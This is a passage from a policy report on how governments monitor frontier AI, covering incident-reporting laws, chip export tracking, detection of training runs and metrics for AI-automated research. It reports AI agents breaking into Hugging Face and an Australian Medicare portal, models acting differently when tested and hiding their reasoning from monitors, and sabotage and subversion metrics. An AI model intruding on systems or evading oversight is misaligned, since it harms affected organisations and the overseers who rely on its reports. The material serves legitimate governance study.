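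The laws contain even less about organisations that run an open model without changing it. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use is hard to track. The laws described here put reporting duties on developers, so they don't require a hospital or bank that downloads such a model to tell anyone. One group of the committee's recommendations is about finding out which models are running.

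### Whether reporting has worked

Very little evidence is public so far. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes a secure website where developers and the public can file reports, but the state has not yet said how many it has received. Its first annual report is due on 1 January 2027, and the law requires the figures to be anonymous and aggregated. If the total is low, readers won't be able to tell whether there were few incidents or developers failed to report them.

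*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study whose lead writer was Scott Singer, is mainly a guide to implementing SB 53. It describes the law as a way to gather evidence in a field where governments risk acting too early or too late. Companies decide how to manage their risks, then disclose the evidence for the state to check. The study calls the law a critical first step, but says California still needs better ways to evaluate models and must make sure developers report enough about serious incidents. Two contributors and an adviser have since moved to Anthropic, California's Office of Emergency Services and OpenAI, all of which have a stake in how the law works.

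Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that SB 53 provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state has to depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. This seems right for the law as passed in 2025, but California has since added some of what was missing. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) mentions two new laws, one creating a framework for independent bodies to assess AI models and one setting up a state register of AI auditors.

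The EU's first use of its powers suggests that many developers neglect even simple duties. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the AI Office sent formal requests for information on 29 August 2026 to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training content nor joined its informal talks on compliance. Publishing this summary is one of the few duties that open developers share with everyone else, but the AI Office did not say how many of the companies make open models. It also sent questions about safety and outside evaluation to other developers, including some of the most advanced. The Commission can fine a company for a misleading answer, and can evaluate a model itself if the documents are not enough.

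But it has few people for such work. The unit that evaluates models has 36, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Providers can use a voluntary code of practice to show they comply with the Act. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among those that signed it, while Meta, long the best-known American developer of open models, did not. Meta must still obey the Act.

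Officials have also learned of serious incidents late, or from the press. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the EU found out from a company blog post, according to Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's negotiators on the AI Act. He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively (Gao 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The duty to report serious incidents had applied to new models for almost a year, but the Commission could not yet fine anyone.

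Australia's government waited much longer to hear about an incident in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It did not find out until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

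OpenAI might not have had to report the breach in California either. Under SB 53, a critical safety incident generally involves death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this greatly raises the risk of catastrophe. An intrusion with minor effects probably meets none of these tests. New York uses the same definition. Even if the breach had qualified, the report would have gone to California's government, and no American law described here would have required anyone to share it with Australia's.

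In November, a panel of experts convened by Governor Newsom recommended that California cut the 15-day deadline to 48 hours and require reports of more kinds of incident, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The panel also wants developers to disclose how much compute they use to automate AI research. These are proposals for the legislature, which returns on 7 December. A shorter deadline would make no difference in a case like the Medicare breach unless the state also widened the definition of an incident, because the deadline applies only once a developer discovers an incident that the law covers.

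## Tracking chips, data centres and cloud customers

A government that doubts a developer's report can compare it with the hardware the developer has bought or rented. A chip has a serial number, comes from one of a few factories and, unlike a published algorithm or a set of weights, is in only one place at a time. Belfield (2024) reports in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers, while the sensitive nuclear goods under international export rules have between 6 and 59 each.

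A chip goes from the factory to a buyer and then into a data centre, where customers often rent it. In April 2026 Ansari sorted 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware by how ready they were. "Currently deployable" methods have working systems or prototypes, "near-term" ones still need engineering work, those that "require R&D" have no working prototype, and a fourth group is speculative. The table gives his ratings for the methods that provide information.

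| Method | Readiness in April 2026 | Use by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of trade data | Currently deployable | Researchers trace suspicious routes through customs data |
| Register of individual chips | Near-term | Proposed |
| Site inspections | Currently deployable | US officials inspect some exported chips |
| Power monitoring | Deployable for finding large sites, near-term for recognising AI | Sites already meter their electricity |
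| Cloud usage records | Currently deployable | Providers keep them for billing |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Near-term | A US rule covers customers from certain countries |
| Location checks by software | Near-term | Nvidia plans to require them of some foreign customers |
| Recognising training from chip activity | Deployable if the owner cooperates, near-term if not | Research |
| Counting operations on the chip | Requires R&D | None |
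| Cryptographic proof of a training run | Requires R&D | None |

### From the factory to the buyer

The first useful record is the name of the company that designed a chip. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the US Commerce Department, introduced extra checks for chip factories and the companies that package finished chips (*Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, 2025). A new rule tightened these checks on 19 November 2026. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), factories must generally presume that certain advanced chips are restricted data-centre chips if the designer or its parent company is in one of a long list of countries, unless the designer has official approval. A factory therefore has to identify each chip's designer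 and the designer's parent company before it ships the chips.

The chips are harder to follow after that. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes several routes to the final customer. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia and others from server builders such as Dell or Super Micro. Distributors usually sell to resellers, and there are a great many of these around the world. American exporters must file the details of each shipment electronically, and officials can compare these with invoices, air waybills and warehouse records. Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of such checks as low because people can forge documents and hide behind shell companies. Once a reseller has the chips, Nvidia isn't responsible for what happens to them unless it knew that the reseller meant to divert them.

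The November rule improves records of advanced chip exports to five countries where the US government sees a high risk of diversion: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Exporters need a licence to send the chips there. If the recipient is an American company, exporters can instead file monthly reports listing the product, quantity, date, final destination and parent companies.

Chip smuggling is already a large business. Senator Mike Rounds' office cites reports of at least eight Chinese networks with deals of more than $100 million each, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. A bill that the Senate passed in May 2026 would give whistleblowers 10–30% of the fines that result from their information. Well-known buyers can also come under suspicion. Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, faces allegations of helping to supply restricted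 chips to China, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

Inspectors can visit a data centre and check serial numbers, but smugglers can stage what they see. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men connected to Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Avellar and Grunewald recount the allegation that the conspirators replaced the missing servers with non-working replicas, complete with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, and that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Inspectors should therefore test whether the equipment works. BIS could also tell a buyer at short notice to send back a few randomly chosen chips, which a buyer who had already passed them on to China would struggle to do. Nobody has yet used this method for export controls, but BIS could try it cheaply,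 which would suit its small budget and outdated technology.

### Finding data centres and their tenants

The closest thing to an American register of large sites was the reporting rule in President Biden's rescinded order. It covered clusters with fast connections between chips and a capacity of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, equivalent to about 100,000 chips that each do 10¹⁵. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

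Without a register, officials can look for construction in satellite images, heat in infrared images, and unusual demand on the electricity grid. Ansari considers these methods ready for finding large clusters, but they work poorly for small ones. The 2022 open model BLOOM, for example, used an average of only about 150 kilowatts during training. Power use alone also doesn't show whether a site is training AI models or simulating the climate.

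Officials who know a site's power use also need to know which chips it contains. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates OpenAI's computing power from the electrical capacity the company disclosed for the data centres it rents. The unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The last column of the table below is the second divided by the third.

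| End of year | Electrical capacity | H100-equivalents | Kilowatts per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 gigawatts | about 100,000 | 2.0 |
| 2024 | 0.6 gigawatts | about 400,000 | 1.5 |
| 2025 | 1.9 gigawatts | about 1.7 million | 1.1 |

Newer chips do more computing with the same electricity. An official who applied the 2023 ratio of computing to electricity to OpenAI's power capacity at the end of 2025 would have estimated that it had 950,000 H100-equivalents, little more than half of Epoch AI's figure.

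A data centre's exterior also doesn't show who is using the chips inside. xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and in 2026 xAI agreed to rent all of it to Anthropic, along with part of Colossus 2. The deal transferred use of the chips from one frontier developer to another, but the building would have looked the same in satellite images before and after.

### Who holds the world's AI compute

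Chip sales give a rough total for the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Not all of these were installed by then. About 16 million were in operation if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six.

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million, or 20–30% of the operating total. Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI compute, but they use much of it for advertising and recommendations, and Google also rents a lot of its share to customers. Epoch AI's first guess is that their frontier laboratories together had about 15% of the world total. Cloud companies that run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers may account for up to another 5%. The five leading developers therefore probably used less than half of the world's AI compute,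 though the highest of these estimates add up to exactly half. Epoch AI calls the figures more tentative than its usual data.

The largest sites account for a small share of total AI computing capacity. The two Colossus data centres had about 550,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, had about 500,000. Together they accounted for about a fifteenth of the 16 million in operation.

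An official with a complete account of the five leading developers would still miss at least 8 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI thinks these chips serve smaller language-model companies, people who run open-weight models, and systems that generate images, recommend products or model biology. Most of this work matters little to anyone tracking the frontier, but 1% of the chips, at 25% utilisation, could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, enough for a training run above California's reporting threshold. Running an open-weight model takes far fewer chips, so its users could be almost anywhere among these 8 million or more.

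The share of compute outside the leading companies may shrink. If OpenAI and Anthropic quadruple their compute each year while the world's triples, their combined share will double in about two and a half years. The leaders still seem to be growing fast. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's compute spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and its growth at fourfold a year. If the leaders' share does rise, officials would be able to find more of the world's compute by asking a few companies.

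### Checks on cloud customers

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, as do many smaller developers, so cloud companies have some of the best evidence about who is training what. To bill customers, they already record which chips each one uses, for how long and how the chips are connected. One customer using thousands of connected chips for weeks suggests a large training run, and cloud companies can see this without reading the customer's code.

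However, each provider sees only its own customers. Ansari cites a calculation that a developer could have split BLOOM's training into 58 jobs of 10²² FLOP each. Under one proposal, providers would add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning as the total approaches a threshold. This would catch a job split among several providers only if they shared their records. Chips in a company's own data centres, where Google and Meta run most of theirs, don't appear in any other provider's records.

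Under the November rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China or another restricted country. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", an official measure of chip speed, which The Vanguard USA equates to about 750 H100s. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that a supplier whose customer refuses to answer questions "is presumed" to know of a prohibited use. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the rule requires a licence even when an intermediary uses the chips to train or supply a model for a restricted company.

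This should make it harder to rent chips quietly in a third country, as the White House accused Moonshot of doing in Thailand. Data centres that already provide such access have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The limit is low enough to cover any training run near the frontier. But in about seven months, 750 H100s at 25% utilisation could match the compute that DeepSeek used to train DeepSeek-V3. A customer could also rent from several data centres, although the rule counts chips at linked sites together.

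Officials learn little about anyone else from the rule. A French start-up could rent 10,000 chips in Norway without such a licence, and BIS might never hear of it.

### Chips that report their location

Location checks could show whether exported chips have stayed where their buyer said they would. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes one popular method. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends a signal to the chip, which replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity. Since no signal travels faster than light, the time *t* before the reply arrives limits the distance *d* between them:

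$$d \leq \frac{ct}{2}$$

where *c* is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second. A chip that answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 km away, so it can't be in mainland China. A slow reply proves much less, because it may only mean that the network is busy.

Combining several landmarks can narrow down the location. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 landmarks would give good accuracy worldwide. CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for location checks, says about 50 miles. Either would usually be enough to identify the country but not the building.

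The method depends on a secret key stored in the chip. Tee and Happel point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access might extract the key. An ordinary computer in Malaysia could then respond in place of a chip in China. They propose identifying each chip by small differences in its hardware instead, and recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy in small tests. Chips in transit or in a warehouse can't respond, and a smuggled chip won't respond if its new owner keeps it offline. Officials would know such a chip was missing, but not where it was.

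In December 2025 Nvidia described its monitoring software, later called Fleet Intelligence, as optional, and said that its chips had no tracking hardware or kill switches. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it would require the software at "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips, and that Nvidia also plans physical inspections but has disclosed no penalties. Nvidia hasn't said when the requirement starts or exactly how it will verify locations. If all 100,000 chips were H100s, they would make up about 0.6% of the compute in operation at the end of 2025.

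Congress may soon pass the Chip Security Act, which would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval it needed agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. The American semiconductor trade association had called such tracking "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Act, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

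The law might not lead to location checks. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the March version let the Commerce Department choose periodic inspections instead and allowed it up to a year to impose a requirement. She argues that inspections must be random or at very short notice, or smugglers will have time to move the evidence.

### Telling training from inference

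Officials can't tell what a chip is doing from its location alone. Ansari reports that software can recognise AI training with 95% accuracy from power use, network traffic and similar measurements when the owner cooperates. In April he found no systematic tests against owners who try to hide training, and no published false-alarm rates for detecting it from power use. Researchers have since begun to provide both.

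*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) describes a probe that measures the current to a single Nvidia H200 chip 10 million times a second. Five-second recordings were enough to distinguish training from inference and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy. The researchers then disguised training as inference in four ways. For three of the four, a detector trained on other disguises still caught at least 99% of the disguised training. The chip's owner can't falsify the measurement with software, but someone has to fit the probe next to the chip.

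Readings from the chip itself are easier to collect but also easier to fake. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) used more than 1,400 records of such readings to teach a classifier to recognise training. The classifier was 98.2% accurate, but only 43–87% accurate on the hardest disguised jobs. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores a way to estimate how busy a chip is from delays in its calculations and memory when officials can't trust the chip's own readings.

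A single meter on a data centre's power supply would be far more practical than a probe on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) explains why such a meter might detect training. In ordinary training, chips draw high power while they calculate and less while they exchange gradients, and they repeat this cycle about once a second. Inference has no such steady rhythm. The training rhythm drifts when a chip overheats or a connection slows down, so a test for one fixed frequency soon loses it. Kimpson and colleagues instead track the drifting signal with the Viterbi algorithm, which finds the signal's most likely path and is also used in sonar.

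In simulations, this method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter needs to take only two readings a second. Of eight ways to hide training, only varying the amount of work in each step enormously defeated the method. This hid training in up to 73% of five-minute recordings, but in small experiments the developer needed 93–267% more compute to reach the same loss. Over a whole day, the detector still caught at least 87% of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. At that rate, officials could expect about one false alarm a week from daily tests of the roughly 140 data centres that had more than 100 megawatts in 2023.

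These results come from a simulated data centre, not a real one, and other equipment with a similar rhythm could cause a false alarm. The method looks for one dominant job. In the simulations, the main job took 90% of the power used for AI, and smaller training and fine-tuning jobs ran in the background whether or not there was anything to detect. Fine-tuning an open-weight model on a few servers in a large data centre would be part of that background. Reinforcement learning might also be hard to recognise because it involves long stretches of inference.

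A meter on the chip could count operations directly, but no such meter is ready. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that engineers use to find faults, but an owner could probably tamper with them. A more secure design spreads 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each with about 40,000 transistors. Together they would use only 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Alternatively, a developer could save copies of the model during training, and an inspector could rerun short sections of the training to check that they lead from one copy to the next. Nobody has yet shown how to do this both securely and efficiently for a large training run.

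### Privacy, trade secrets and power

Cloud companies' customers have good reasons to object to such tracking. Even a record without code or data can show a competitor that a company has started a large training run. Belfield describes a way to reveal less, in which an auditor sends puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an unreported training run, but the auditor learns nothing about the content of the work. Some chips can also do calculations in a sealed area and prove facts about those calculations without showing the data. Ansari says this doesn't yet work across the many chips of a frontier training run, and that more privacy will always mean weaker verification.

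Avellar and Grunewald suggest combining methods to deal with smuggling, using location checks continuously and sending inspectors when something looks wrong. They expect that any method can be evaded, but think a method is useful if it makes evasion more expensive. That standard is reasonable for export controls, where officials mainly want to reduce the number of chips that get through, but it is less reassuring for a government that wants to know whether one dangerous model exists.

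The objection about concentrated power is harder to answer. A register of chips could help an oppressive government find and suppress researchers, and a remote kill switch would give the few countries that control chip production power over everyone else. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that the Chip Security Act rules out any requirement for a kill switch. But the location records would go to an American company and American officials, and the government of Malaysia or Brazil might have to ask them about chips on its own territory. There are proposals to share control among several countries, but none is very detailed.

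Strict controls could also make chips harder to track. Every American record of factories, sales and locations depends on Nvidia and a few other companies making nearly all the best chips. China is building its own industry, and Ansari cites a model in which excessive controls speed this up. Chinese chips in Chinese data centres would appear in none of these records, so foreign governments would have to rely on satellites, power data and spies. Secure meters built into chips may come too late to help. By one estimate, they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely, so they would not be common before 2032 even if work began now.

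## Tracking capabilities, automated research and staff

Even perfect records of every AI chip would probably not have shown officials the recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress. METR, the research group that studied the company from August to October 2026, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's guess that about 80% of the acceleration came from using AI in the research itself. To notice a change like this, officials have to test models repeatedly or find out what is happening inside the companies.

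### Repeated tests and their limits

A government laboratory that gives every new model the same tests can see how fast abilities are improving, regardless of how much developers spent on compute. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on an index of combined benchmarks began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. METR's measurements of how long a task AI models can complete showed a 40% acceleration in October 2024. Because the size and date of the acceleration differ between the two, an official would want more than one measure.

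Open-weight models make it easier to track capabilities over time. Their files don't change, so a laboratory can run a test invented in 2027 on a model from 2024. This is harder with closed models, which companies update and retire. Shared testing software also lets several governments run the same test in the same way. Sharing the test questions is less helpful because developers may then train on them.

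Counting unreleased models raises the measured pace of AI progress. METR estimated that scores on the index Anthropic uses had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7, and Infobae reports that METR's was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. METR thought its estimate might be too high, since the index covers tasks that are easy to check and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR put the overall acceleration at 1.3 to 3 times.

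A series of test results also stops showing progress once models reach the top of the scale. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that models' scores on a test of reproducing research results rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, close to the longest time METR's tasks could measure. Officials then need harder tests, and they have to give several models both the old and new tests to link the two series of results.

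Even a well-made test shows only what a model did with particular instructions, tools and time limits. A low score is weak evidence that nobody could get a higher one, because the testers may not have known how to get the best out of the model. Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that tests for misbehaviour may underestimate it for this reason.

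People can also change an open model's capabilities after it has been tested. *The Closing Window* counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if people could modify it into one that is. To apply that definition, testers would have to fine-tune a copy for dangerous tasks before testing it. They would still learn only what they could achieve with their own skill and budget, and a better fine-tuning method might appear a month later.

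The UK AI Security Institute reported in May 2026 that existing ways of overseeing AI systems mostly worked but could get worse in more than twenty ways. By December, it had found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models solve more hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and are better at controlling what their written reasoning shows. This also affects capability tests, because testers who can't read how a model worked have little more than the score to tell them whether it misunderstood a task or failed on purpose.

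### Fourteen measures of automated research

If AI does more of the research, a company could improve its models faster with the same chips and staff. Chan and colleagues, most of them at the research centre GovAI, proposed 14 metrics for tracking this automation. Some cover how much of the research is automated and how that affects progress, and others cover whether people still understand and control the work. The table gives their ratings of how feasible each metric is and how sensitive the results would be.

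| Metric | What the company would record | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research tests | Scores on tasks such as replicating papers | High | Low |
| Comparisons with people | Results of human, AI and mixed teams on the same tasks | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Oversight drills | Share of deliberate sabotage that its monitoring catches | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
| Misalignment tests | How readily models sabotage work, deceive or cheat | High | Low to moderate |
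| Compute efficiency | Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given score | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Staff surveys | Researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps | High | Low |
| High-stakes decisions | AI's part in choices such as launching a training run | Low to moderate | High |
| Researchers' time | Time spent on each activity, from tracking software | Moderate | Low to moderate |
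| Defects | Errors in AI-generated work, by amount of review | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Subversion incidents | Attempts by AI to undermine real research | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Researchers | Their number, seniority and performance | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| Use of compute | Split among training, experiments, internal use and customers | Moderate to high | High |
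| Capital share | Compute as a share of research spending | High | Moderate |
| Permissions | What AI may do with and without human approval | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

Chan and colleagues suggest reporting four of these metrics confidentially to governments: high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, use of compute and capital share. These include the only two metrics they rate as highly sensitive. A company would be unlikely to publish how it divides its chips between training and internal AI agents, but it might tell an official who kept the figure secret or released only an industry total.

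The capital share is the simplest to calculate:

$$\text{capital share} = \frac{\text{compute costs for R\&D}}{\text{total R\&D spending}} \times 100$$

The share of a company's research spending that goes to compute should rise as AI takes over work that people used to do. But it can also rise for other reasons. Suppose a company spends $900 million on research compute and $300 million on staff and everything else, so that compute's share is 75%. If the company doubles its compute spending for one very large training run, the share rises to 86% without any more automation. An official would also need figures on how the company uses its compute to see whether the extra chips were training a model or running AI systems that do research.

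Most of the metrics describe automation that has already happened, so any warning may come too late to act on. Companies would also collect the data themselves, and Chan and colleagues note that a company might understate its automation for fear of government intervention. They recommend that outsiders corroborate the results or run the surveys. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) adds that neither their proposal nor Anthropic's published figures specify a value at which anyone should limit automation.

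Open weights reveal almost nothing about automated research. An analyst can't tell from the files whether people or AI agents designed a model's training. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* notes that developers of both open and closed models disclose very little about how they work. Open models also let small laboratories automate their research on their own servers, where no outside provider has a record of it.

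### What the 26% figure tells a government

In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate that Claude led 26% of its own AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale used for the estimate, which was developed by Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI has no part in a task, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

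Anthropic based these estimates on Slack messages and other internal records, so they depend on which records it examined, how it divided research into tasks and how much weight it gave each task. It also used AI to rate the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged the risk of doing so, and that no standard method exists. A government therefore can't conclude that a company reporting 15% is less automated than Anthropic. The sharp rise since February may also exaggerate how much Claude improved, because a modest improvement could have moved many tasks from AL3 to AL4 at about the same time.

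Nor does the figure show how much faster the research goes. If AI does a share *a* of the work *s* times as fast as people did, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{(1-a) + a/s}$$

If *a* is 0.26, the speed-up is 1.31 when Claude works ten times as fast, and can't exceed 1.35 even if Claude works instantly. METR's estimate of the acceleration two months later was about 2. The two are only roughly comparable, because METR measured how fast the models were improving. Even so, much of the gain presumably came from the larger share of work in which Claude only collaborated.

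The same formula shows why the last part of the work matters so much. If AI did 90% of the work instantly, research could go at most ten times as fast, and at 99% the limit would be a hundred times. That rise of nine percentage points would matter far more than the 25-point rise between February and August. Chan and colleagues similarly argue that automating a final task that only people can do, such as setting the direction of research, might barely change the metrics but greatly accelerate progress.

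If Anthropic keeps its method the same, officials can still use the number to see whether the share is rising, and a jump of this size gives them good reason to ask for the underlying data. But they can't tell from the percentage alone what the jump means. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* found that some observers see the growing use of AI in research as the start of a self-improvement loop, while others see it as ordinary tool use.

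Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also covers oversight and compute. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. A monitor checked their actions beforehand and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or at least 21,000 in the month. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for automated review, and people looked at about 50 of them. The low rate of blocking may mean that the agents behaved well or that the monitor missed things, and the published figures aren't enough to tell which. In one week in July, about 6% of research compute went to safety work, but one week is too short a period to judge the rest of the year by.

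Staff surveys are easier to collect but less reliable. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's employees estimated on average that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and individual productivity gains do not speed up the whole company by the same amount. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey for its sample size and the framing of its questions.

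### A proposal for compulsory disclosure

Anthropic can stop publishing these figures at any time. In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, writes that this would give the US government a closer look at that use.

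The group had described such a duty in August, in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026). Under that framework, each covered developer would report confidentially to the federal government on its research automation every quarter and after any material change. The government would also examine developers itself and assign audits to accredited private firms. Those checks would partly answer the objection that companies collect their own figures.

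Quarterly reports may be too slow by themselves, because at twice the earlier pace, three months contain as much progress as six months used to. Reports of material changes could arrive sooner, but that would depend on what counts as material. If Anthropic had to report each ten-point rise in Claude's share, officials would have heard about the increase at least twice between February and August, but if only full autonomy counted, they would have heard nothing outside the quarterly reports. A small firm that automates its research with a downloaded model would presumably not be a covered developer.

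The White House has so far relied on promises. Leading companies signed a joint commitment in the autumn to maintain internal controls and have an outside auditor check them. The companies choose their auditors, who need no government licence. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* supports this flexibility and says the Federal Trade Commission could punish a company that broke its public promise. It criticises the commitment for not explaining when the government may intervene.

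Compulsory incident reporting may come next. A task force headed by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is considering it, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Clayton cited a case in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department's website during testing. President Trump set up the task force on 4 October and gave it 120 days, so its recommendations are due around the beginning of February 2027. Incident reports would alert officials to problems, but a company could automate most of its research without having an incident to report.

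### Whistleblowers, interviews and inspectors

Employees can tell a government what their company left out. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Another employee, Evan Hubinger, publicly agreed. In July, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. Like the anonymous warnings that Axios reported, these statements contain no test results or training plans.

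A protected whistleblower could give officials such details without publishing them. California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers to punish certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the state attorney general or federal authorities. It also requires large developers to have an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the protections cover only employees whose job is to deal with the risk of critical safety incidents, so a researcher who saw an unexpected jump in ability while training a model might not qualify. Reports of a result that was impressive but neither catastrophically dangerous nor illegal would not be covered either.

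Officials can learn from whistleblowers without access to a company's computers, but they can't choose what they learn or when. Whistleblowing also works less well as open tools spread development among more organisations. A company with thousands of employees has many people who might speak up, while a group of three friends who fine-tune an open model may have none.

Officials can ask staff their own questions in interviews if the company agrees or the law requires it. METR's interviews helped it learn how researchers used AI. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that AI could not yet, by itself, make major contributions to the most important parts of training, but that researchers described "signs of life". Staff can also explain plans and obstacles that no benchmark would reveal. But METR changed its mind several times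 about what might slow Anthropic down, and was not confident in its conclusion that nothing major would do so in the next 12 months.

Published papers make interviews easier to arrange because they name the people who know a subject. Open tools also increase the number of people worth interviewing. *The Closing Window* supports regular interviews to enforce limits on research, but warns that rules aimed at human researchers would be far less effective once AI could do the research. Officials might then learn more from AI agents' logs than from the people supervising the agents. Chan and colleagues note that AI systems leave a more complete record of their work than people do, though the UK institute's findings suggest that parts of this record are becoming less informative.

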